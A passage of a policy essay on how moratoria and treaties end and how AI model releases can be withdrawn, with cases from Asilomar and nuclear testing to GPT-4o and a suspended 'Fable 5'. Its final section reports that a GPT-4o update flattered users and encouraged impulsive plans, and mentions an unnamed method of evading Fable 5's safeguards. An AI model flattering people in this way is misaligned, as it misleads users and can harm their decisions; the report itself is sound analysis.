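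The pause lasted seven months, but Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975, describes about five years of hearings, lawsuits and draft bills. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until the following February. Congress considered national legislation but never passed it, so NIH could relax its own guidelines without congressional approval.

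The scientists at Asilomar restarted the work with precautions before it was proven safe, and the experiments then produced the evidence that justified dropping most of them. Berg and Singer recommend this approach for other uncertain hazards. They helped organise the conference, so they are not neutral, but they could point to millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Asilomar is the closest precedent for Finke's proposal to relax an AI limit in steps.

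The precedent has an important weakness, however, because the feared danger turned out to be more or less absent and nobody had to decide what to do with ambiguous results. One serious laboratory outbreak in 1976 could have led Congress to pass a much less flexible law.

### Nuclear testing, a pause that ended in a burst

After radioactive fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and children's teeth, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. All three stopped testing within days, though they had no treaty, inspectors or agreed notice period. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests for a year, and he later extended the suspension to the end of 1959. He then announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. It did not resume for another twenty months.

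France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened, especially over Berlin. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb on 1 September.

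The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests before the end of the year. One, on 30 October, released as much energy as about 50 million tonnes of TNT and remains the largest explosion people have produced. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy explained that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

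The nuclear powers conducted 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. Some of these were tests the moratorium had postponed, since designers had kept developing weapons during it. From 1959 to 1962 there were 252 tests, or 63 a year on average. There had been 55 in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when governments were hurrying to finish before the halt. So the moratorium may not have increased the number of tests over the whole period, but it did concentrate them, and many were very large. The tests of 1961 and 1962 released more than half the explosive energy of all atmospheric tests in history.

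The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed in 1961, two years before the 1963 treaty, although Barnett lists it among the moratoria that became permanent. Governments reached the treaty as a new agreement after the burst of testing and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and it still allowed underground tests. The moratorium is better evidence that an informal pause between rivals can end suddenly, and that a government that secretly prepares to resume gains a lead of several months.

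### Gain-of-function research, paused twice

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other organism new abilities. The controversial ones could make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, and set up a review of individual proposals instead. Barnett counts this as a moratorium that ended quickly.

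Another pause began less than eight years later. A stricter review policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the pause was to last until a safer and more enforceable policy was in place. The office missed its early September deadline, Reason (2025) noted.

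The new policy appeared in July 2026, about ten months late. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once agencies have published their guidance and set up an outside review body. But the policy also bans federal support for any work that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects outside that definition can regain their funding, while the rest will move from a temporary suspension to a ban. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

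The second pause therefore fits Barnett's pattern of temporary halts that become lasting. The main change between the two pauses was the Covid-19 pandemic, which turned a technical argument among virologists into a partisan dispute about whether a laboratory had caused the pandemic. An observer in 2018 would have considered the 2014 pause safely over. Both pauses applied only to federal funding, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue their work.

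### Three restrictions that lasted

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, though no law established the moratorium. In June 1999, five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and the Commission approved a type of sweetcorn for import in May 2004. Governments had set a condition, met it and ended the halt, much as supporters of an AI pause would hope.

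Lifting the moratorium hardly changed European farming, though. For more than a decade, the only genetically modified crop that EU farmers have grown commercially has been an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved before the moratorium. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half of them banned it in all or part of the country. Companies had little reason to develop crops for a market where many shoppers did not want them and national governments could exclude them.

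The whaling moratorium shows that a restriction can continue even after officials meet the technical part of a condition. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that regulates whaling, voted to set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season. It also promised to assess whale populations by 1990 and consider other limits. Its scientists devised a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take. The commission accepted it in 1994 but has never used it to allow a hunt, because members could not agree on inspections and many governments had come to oppose commercial whaling on any terms. A change would need the support of three-quarters of those voting.

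Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling, resumed hunting in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006 under a reservation, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to do the same. But hunters take far fewer whales than they once did, and several populations have recovered strongly. A restriction can last for forty years because people still have good reasons to want it, so its age is weak evidence that it was a mistake.

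The American ban on supersonic flight over land is easier to criticise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 1973 to protect people and property from sonic booms. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer that built a quiet supersonic aircraft would still have needed special permission to fly it. This weakened the incentive for research that could have justified lifting the ban. In January 2025, the company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days.

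The FAA proposed the repeal on 2 July 2026, more than a year after the order. The proposal would allow supersonic flight by aircraft whose booms are quiet enough, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). The FAA aims to finish this rule and a second one, on noise limits, by mid-2027. Ending the 53-year-old rule may therefore take two years, even under the unusually favourable conditions of a presidential order, new technology and a single responsible agency.

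### When an industry does not return

Belgium's 2003 nuclear law banned new plants and required existing reactors to close after forty years. Parliament repealed it by a large majority in May 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy expensive and supplies uncertain. By the end of 2025, five of Belgium's seven reactors had closed. The other two can run until 2035 under a deal the government and the owner made before the repeal, and the owner showed no interest in building more. Sweden's parliament voted in 2010 to let companies replace old reactors, but more than ten years later nobody had started building one.

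Part of the explanation is that an industry loses the skills for difficult work when it stops doing it. France never banned nuclear power, but it began no new reactors between 1991 and 2007. The next one, at Flamanville, was supposed to take about five years and took seventeen. In an official review in 2019, the industrialist Jean-Martin Folz attributed the delay partly to a widespread loss of skills, including in welding. Experienced workers had retired and suppliers had moved into other business. Since France had no ban, the long gap in construction must have been enough to cause this loss of skills.

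It can be hard to tell how much a restriction contributed to an industry's decline. Congress cancelled funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. The British and French airliner, Concorde, burned so much fuel that airlines put only fourteen into service. Japanese people now eat about 1% as much whale meat as they did in the early 1960s, and most of that decline came before the moratorium on commercial whaling. Lifting the restrictions would not have brought these industries back to their former size.

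AI developers would probably lose less expertise than reactor builders during a pause of a few years, because they would still run, repair and sell the permitted models, which takes many of the same skills. The knowledge most at risk is how to manage the largest training runs. That knowledge could be lost if the pause lasted until most of the people who had managed such runs retired, and if the pause were worldwide, there would be no foreign company to buy it from.

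### What separated the short moratoria from the long

A small group could end most of the short moratoria without anyone else's consent. The Asilomar scientists voted on their own halt, Khrushchev didn't need American agreement, and the Obama administration's pause was an administrative decision that the next administration could reverse. By contrast, the whaling commission needs three-quarters of the votes to lift its moratorium. But restrictions that are easy to lift can also last a long time. The FAA could have proposed ending the supersonic ban at any point in 53 years, and an ordinary majority could have repealed Belgium's law at any time.

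In those two cases there was little commercial pressure for repeal. For decades, no manufacturer had a quiet supersonic airliner to sell. Molecular biologists, however, badly wanted to return to a promising new field, and the first biotechnology companies appeared soon after Asilomar. AI developers would press even harder to restart.

However, public opposition can outweigh commercial value. Large seed companies wanted to sell modified crops in Europe, and the United States challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, but many European voters disliked the technology and governments had little to gain by defending it. If a disaster led to an AI pause, public anger might keep the pause in force long after companies had made a reasonable safety case. Public fear of recombinant DNA faded partly because research resumed and nothing went wrong, which could not happen during a complete halt.

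End dates mattered less than one might expect, mainly because none of these moratoria was set to end automatically unless members voted to renew it. The American suspension of nuclear tests formally expired in 1959, but the halt continued for diplomatic reasons. The whaling commission's 1990 deadline required only a review, so members who favored the moratorium could let the deadline pass. These cases therefore don't really test sunset clauses.

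We also cannot tell from these cases which factor mattered most, because the short moratoria differed from the long ones in several ways at once. Nor are the well-known cases a random sample. A halt that became a lasting ban, or ended dramatically, is more likely to be famous than one that officials quietly lifted. On the other hand, the whaling moratorium has not ended, so an average of the completed cases would understate how long moratoria last.

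### What larger datasets show

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied persistence in a much larger sample of more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900. Every vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The outcome of such a close vote is nearly a matter of chance, so policies that barely passed should be similar in other respects to those that barely failed. Any later difference between them probably results from the vote itself.

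Many of the policies that narrowly failed became law in the next few decades, but after that the gap between them and the policies that narrowly passed stopped closing. A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of those that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed, so winning a close vote raised a policy's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points. Smaller samples of laws from Congress, state legislatures and other countries showed a similar pattern.

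Freitas-Groff found little sign that policies last because they create their own supporters, as Coate and Morris's theory suggests. The best explanation seemed to be that people stop paying attention once a vote is over. Policies that had attracted more news coverage, or directly affected more people, persisted less. An AI pause would affect very large companies and stay in the news, so it would probably not last as long as a typical state law. Pause advocates can also lose from persistence, because the same inattention can keep a narrowly defeated restriction from passing for decades.

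Close votes are not typical of all policies. In Freitas-Groff's simulation, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after a century for proposals with more than 55% support, because such proposals tended to pass eventually anyway. Voters also often reversed narrow defeats later in local votes on preserving land (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023, *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*).

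In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead counted 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. They then modelled how long laws last, using the kind of model medical researchers use for patient survival. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that repeal was most likely when a united party returned to power after a long time in the minority. Congress also often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. An AI pause might not follow that pattern, because the danger might not end as clearly as a war does.

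Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* compares sixty years of bills and finds that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. Repeal was most likely within ten years of a law's passage and much less likely after that. Ragusa also found little evidence that legislators repeal laws to fix defective policies. This is a reason to doubt that governments will lift a pause once researchers learn that it is unnecessary. However, the count of repeals leaves out laws that Congress weakened by amendment, stopped funding or allowed to expire. In 2017, for example, Congress failed to repeal Barack Obama's health-care law but cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero.

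Government agencies close more often than their reputation suggests. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 US agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 (59%) had closed by the end of 1997. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found only 27 closures, but he left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Agencies were more likely to close when their political opponents took power. Lewis's count of closures includes some agencies that changed their name, location and function but kept many of their staff. Lewis notes that the government rarely gives up an activity altogether and usually moves it to another agency.

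The agencies Lewis studied closed at a rate of about 3.8% a year (251 closures in 6,550 agency-years). If 80% of narrowly passed state policies survive for a century, they disappear at an average rate of about 0.2% a year. If these rates stayed constant, an agency would last about 26 years on average and a policy about 450.

The more relevant number for an AI pause is the lifting rate, the yearly chance that governments end a restriction once it is no longer needed. None of these studies measured this rate, because their samples include many policies and agencies that people still wanted. The rate for unneeded restrictions should be higher than the rates they found, and higher still for a restriction that stops a valuable industry and stays in the news. But even a rate of 10% would leave an unnecessary pause in place for ten more years on average.

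## How states leave treaties

A government may be able to leave an international AI pause without waiting for every other government to lift it. Whether it can leave, and what it may do afterwards, depends on the text of the agreement and on how the remaining members react.

### The default rules

The main source of law on leaving treaties is the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. China has joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

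Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. The parties can end the whole treaty in the same ways. An AI pause set by treaty would therefore be legally simple to lift if every party agreed, but unless the treaty provided otherwise, a single party could prevent it.

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties with no provisions on ending or leaving them. A state can leave one only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) recounts that the drafters disagreed about which treaties carry an implied right. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed letting states leave alliances and trade treaties but not peace or disarmament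 treaties. The final text left out that list. But an AI pause looks a lot like disarmament, so a government trying to leave one that had no exit clause would probably have a weak case.

North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, in 1997. A UN committee concluded that no state could leave it, and the UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Denmark refused. North Korea gave in and submitted an overdue human rights report in 2000. But it had little to gain by leaving, and other governments have ignored the rule when they cared more about getting out. Early in the Cold War, the Soviet Union and eight allies walked out of the World Health Organization, which also had no exit clause. They later returned and paid part of the dues they had missed.

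Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But the negotiators would worry about outsiders from the start, so a member could hardly call the change unforeseen. The discovery that advanced AI was safe would raise the same difficulty, because the parties to a temporary pause would have anticipated it. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that lawyers disagree about whether Article 62 works in practice.

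Article 60, on serious breaches, would probably be more useful. If one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others, each can suspend its own obligations towards everyone. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would surely qualify. An AI pause could therefore end lawfully without anyone withdrawing, if enough members believed that one had cheated.

### What a withdrawal clause contains

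Most treaties with a withdrawal clause don't require a reason for leaving, but arms-control treaties usually do. The standard wording lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Since the state makes that decision, the wording rarely prevents an exit, but it obliges the government to give reasons that others can dispute.

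The next element is the notice period, which Helfer reports is most often twelve or six months. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. He found that this was at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements analysed in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so roughly seven in ten of them give the other parties longer to respond. A state can cancel its notice at any time before it takes effect, so the parties can also use the period to bargain.

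During the notice period, the departing state must keep all its obligations, and after leaving it remains responsible for any breach it committed while bound by the treaty. But it can often use the notice period to prepare for what the treaty forbids. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships and required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended for everyone two years later. By then Japanese designers had spent about two years on the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. Shipbuilders began construction in November 1937. If an AI agreement limited only training runs, a departing state could likewise spend its notice period building data centres.

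Some duties can continue after a state leaves a treaty. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, existing investments keep their protection for 20 years after a withdrawal (Huikuri 2023). A departing state also remains bound by its other treaties and by customary law.

Treaties can delay the first exit too. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no notice of withdrawal for three years, and then required another year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020. Membership did not make it cooperate during that time, and his administration dismantled many of the policies that the country needed to meet its target. The delay still had some value because it shortened the country's absence. President Biden took office eleven weeks after the exit, and the United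 States rejoined in February 2021.

| Agreement | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events | 3 months | The state must also notify the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Extraordinary events | 6 months | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Extraordinary events | 6 months | None |
| New START | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Expired in 2026 after one extension |
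| Landmine ban | Any, with a full explanation | 6 months | A state at war must wait until the war ends |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Any | 3 months, then the start of the next month | None |
| Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | Extraordinary events | 12 months | The state gives up or disables its AI chips |

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties in the study, or 3.5%, lost any members. A few treaties apparently turned out badly for many of their members. The rate of withdrawal stayed about the same or fell slightly over the period, after allowing for the growing number of states and treaties.

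The right to leave probably matters more than these figures indicate, because a government can also use it as a threat. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, then rejoined. A powerful member of an AI agreement could threaten to leave unless the others raised the compute limit.

Security agreements are less likely than most to include a withdrawal clause. In a random sample of 142 agreements, Koremenos and Nau found such clauses in 60%, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. Most agreements in the sample had only two parties, so either one's withdrawal would have ended the agreement.

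Leaving a treaty can also require approval from fewer people than joining it. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, but *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, concludes from historical practice that the president can withdraw without asking the Senate. An American commitment to an AI pause could therefore be much easier to drop than to make. Any statute Congress had passed to enforce the pause on companies would still remain in force until Congress repealed it.

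### Five arms-control cases

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. They asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, while negotiating with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

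After the 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that only one day remained of the notice it had given in 1993 and later suspended. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and the treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea has left. North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. A full three months' notice would have made little difference, because North Korea had built much of its programme while still a member.

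The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was much more orderly. This 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, because a country with good defences might be more willing to strike first. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying the country needed protection from terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended six months later. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never come into force. But the two governments had signed another arms-reduction treaty during the notice period, and the United States did not have its first new interceptor in place until 2004. The longer-term effects are harder to judge. In 2018 President Putin presented several nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them, though Russia might have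 built some of them anyway.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the Trump administration cited the missile as a breach, suspended its own obligations and gave notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a kind the treaty had banned. It could act so quickly because the treaty had never banned research and the test used an existing naval missile. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but dropped this promise in August 2025.

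In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. No state had left it before. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they argued that its invasion of Ukraine had made them less safe. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining, so leaving restored its right to use mines but not its stockpile. All five remain bound by a separate agreement that restricts how armies lay mines.

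Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty because a state at war must wait until the war ends to withdraw. The rule was meant to hold states to the ban when they would most want to break it, but it did not stop Ukraine from announcing in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Several members objected that the text contains no right to suspend.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired without either country withdrawing. It allowed a single extension, which they used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. About a week later, Russia's foreign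 minister said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This left the two countries with an informal restraint much like the nuclear test moratorium of 1958.

### Easy and hard exits

An easy exit makes states more willing to join. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI pause is worthwhile, in which case joining is worth 10 to it. If the pause turns out to be unnecessary, the government loses 50 if it can never leave, but only 10 if it can leave after a notice period. Its expected results are

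no exit: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

exit: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

The government will therefore join only if it can leave. But its rivals can leave too. Suppose that a rival's departure from a worthwhile pause would turn the gain of 10 into a loss of 15. If the chance of such a departure is 30%, the expected result falls to

0.8 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15) − 0.2 × 10 = 0.

Above 30%, the government will refuse to join even if it can withdraw. So a withdrawal clause can make an agreement possible or ruin it, depending on how much the members trust one another to stay.

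*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* reaches a related conclusion in a more general model of economic agreements. Because a state might leave, governments should agree to less cooperation at the start, but they should never choose a level that rules out exit entirely. That may be good advice for trade, where other countries can recover from one departure. It is less clearly right for AI if a single departure could lead to a catastrophe.

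States have cheated even on treaties they could easily have left. The usual objection to a hard exit, that states will cheat if they can't leave, is therefore plausible but has only limited support from the historical cases. The Soviet Union, for example, could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice, but it ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. North Korea also broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty before trying to leave it. If the American accusation was correct, Russia did the same with its missile treaty.

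These governments had a good reason to cheat instead of leaving. A state that leaves openly releases its rivals from the treaty, or at least warns them. If it cheats without being caught, it gets the forbidden weapon while the other members still comply. Making exit easier won't remove that incentive. It mainly helps with governments that are honest about wanting to leave, such as Finland's, and with states that would otherwise never have joined.

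### The draft AI agreement's exit

Scher and colleagues made their draft ban on superintelligence very hard to leave. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A state can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the usual wording in arms-control treaties. It must give twelve months' notice, the same as under the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

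During those twelve months, the state must help the others make sure that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI once it has left. It must either permanently disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or move it to a place abroad that the executive council approves. The same applies to advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties.

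A state that leaves also remains exposed to what the draft calls protective actions. If credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence, members may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. Other members agree not to treat these as aggression. The draft mentions stronger measures that governments could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

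A state that leaves under these terms is worse off than one that stays. Members can keep their chips in monitored data centres and run permitted AI on them, while a state that leaves loses its chips and still can't build anything more advanced. The clause therefore gives a state almost no way to correct a mistake. If a government became convinced that advanced AI was safe, it could resume development only by persuading the United States and China to amend the agreement.

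The twelve-month notice period could also do lasting damage. A new government might cancel the withdrawal notice after ten months, as treaty law normally allows, but the country might already have destroyed its chips.

The legal basis for enforcing these terms is mixed. States can agree to duties that continue after they leave, so a former member could not easily object to giving up its chips. But the UN Charter overrides other treaties and generally prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence would cover pre-emptive strikes against a superintelligence project. Many international lawyers accept self-defence only against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent, which would be hard to show for a training run. A country that had never joined could object even more strongly, since a treaty can't impose duties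 on a state without its consent.

The argument for making a treaty hard to leave is that one departure could start a race that kills everyone. If that is right, an agreement has to prevent states from leaving and resuming development. But governments less worried about extinction will be much more reluctant to sign such a treaty.

### Whether a state that leaves can resume

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, is about as easy to leave as a treaty can be. Under Article 35, a member can leave at any time without giving a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a notice that arrived on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. The convention aims to keep the use of AI, especially by public authorities, consistent with human rights and democracy, and it sets no limit on training.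 A state's exit would mostly affect people in its own territory, so the other members would have little reason to make leaving difficult.

If an AI pause had the same exit article, a departing state would be legally free to resume development after about four months. But most states would depend on the few foreign companies that make advanced chips, and the remaining members could cut off supplies. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, but it needed far less foreign equipment to make plutonium than a country without an advanced chip industry would need to develop frontier AI.

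The United States and China are the main exceptions. Either could resume development with the chips and engineers it already had. The harsh terms of Article XV would do least to restrain these two, because nobody could safely seize or bomb the data centres of a nuclear power. The draft would bind smaller countries tightly, but the two countries most able to build superintelligence would stay mainly because each knew the other would resume if it did.

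If the United States left because it had good evidence that development was safe, its exit would probably end the pause for everyone, and rightly so. If its evidence was bad, its exit would start a race. A withdrawal clause treats both cases the same if the departing state judges its own reasons. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement within four months of leaving. A state could rejoin an AI agreement just as quickly, but any model weights it had published in the meantime would still be in circulation.

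## Which AI releases can be withdrawn

Whether a developer can withdraw an AI model depends mostly on who holds the weights. The developer can shut the model down at any time if every copy is on computers it controls, but once other people have copies, it can only ask them to stop using the model.

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | How the developer can withdraw it | What remains afterwards |
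|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Stop running the model | Code, data and research it helped to produce |
| Restricted access | The developer, sometimes with a cloud partner | Close a few customers' accounts | Those customers' results |
| Public hosted service | The developer and its cloud partners | Send users' requests to another model | Saved answers, and habits and products that depended on the model |
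| Open weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Delete its own copy and ask others to do the same | Every copy whose owner refuses |
| Stolen weights | The thief, and anyone the thief supplies | None, unless investigators find every copy | The thief's copies |

### Models on the developer's own servers

A model that never leaves the company is the easiest to withdraw. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. No customers had to give up a model they relied on. But internal use can still have lasting effects, because deleting a model doesn't remove the code it wrote for the company or the training data it produced for its successor.

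Restricted access lets a few outside users try a model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release at the end of September 2026 and withheld it from the public. Companies often treat restricted access as a stage before a wider launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from a version for a handful of organisations to a public one in less than three months.

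Users of a public service such as ChatGPT never receive the weights, so engineers can withdraw the model by changing the setting that determines which model answers. This can take minutes. Anthropic received the order to suspend Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was cutting off all users, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The software company Notion disabled the model in its product that day and moved customers' automated assistants to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026).

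A company can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported method of evading Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99% of cases. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. He could make that threat only because the weights had never left servers controlled by Anthropic or its partners.

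Withdrawing a model does not necessarily make its capabilities unavailable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models and that all of them could produce the one working attack Fable 5 had produced. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the suspension was unnecessary, but if its tests were accurate, the order removed a product but left the disputed capability widely available.

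### How dependence makes withdrawal costly

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, shows that a model becomes harder to withdraw as people get used to it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company gave ChatGPT users an update that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Some expert testers had thought the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because people in a small trial liked it.

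By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier weights, but it could not undo conversations that had already happened. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company acknowledged that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The rollback would have come too late for anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking medicine with the flattering version's encouragement.

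OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model's people-pleasing style. Others told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work to another model.

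The company adjusted the personality of its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in response to these complaints. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Out of 500 million users, that is still half a million people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of them were trying to recreate the model.

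Even this retirement was incomplete. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and OpenAI kept offering it to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI ended developers' access to one version in February, though, after about three months' notice, VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI was technically able to remove GPT-4o for good in August 2025, but users' dependence on the model delayed its removal by six months. The delay was a commercial decision, and the company would presumably have moved faster in an emergency. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within hours when the government ordered it to. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so people had had much less time to rely on it than on GPT-4o, which had been available for fifteen months when OpenAI first tried to remove it.

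Withdrawing a model will probably become more disruptive as organisations build models into essential services. After the Fable 5 suspension, Nadia Kadhim of the European non-profit Aithos warned that hospitals, energy providers and banks could lose services they need without notice or a right of appeal, according to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*. An official who suspected that a widely used model was dangerous would have to weigh the harm of switching it off against the harm of leaving it on.

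Withdrawing a model disrupts its users less when they have a good substitute, as Notion's customers did with Opus 4.8. If a government withdrew every model above some level of capability, users would have no equally good substitute. Most pause proposals avoid this problem because they would stop new training but leave existing models running.

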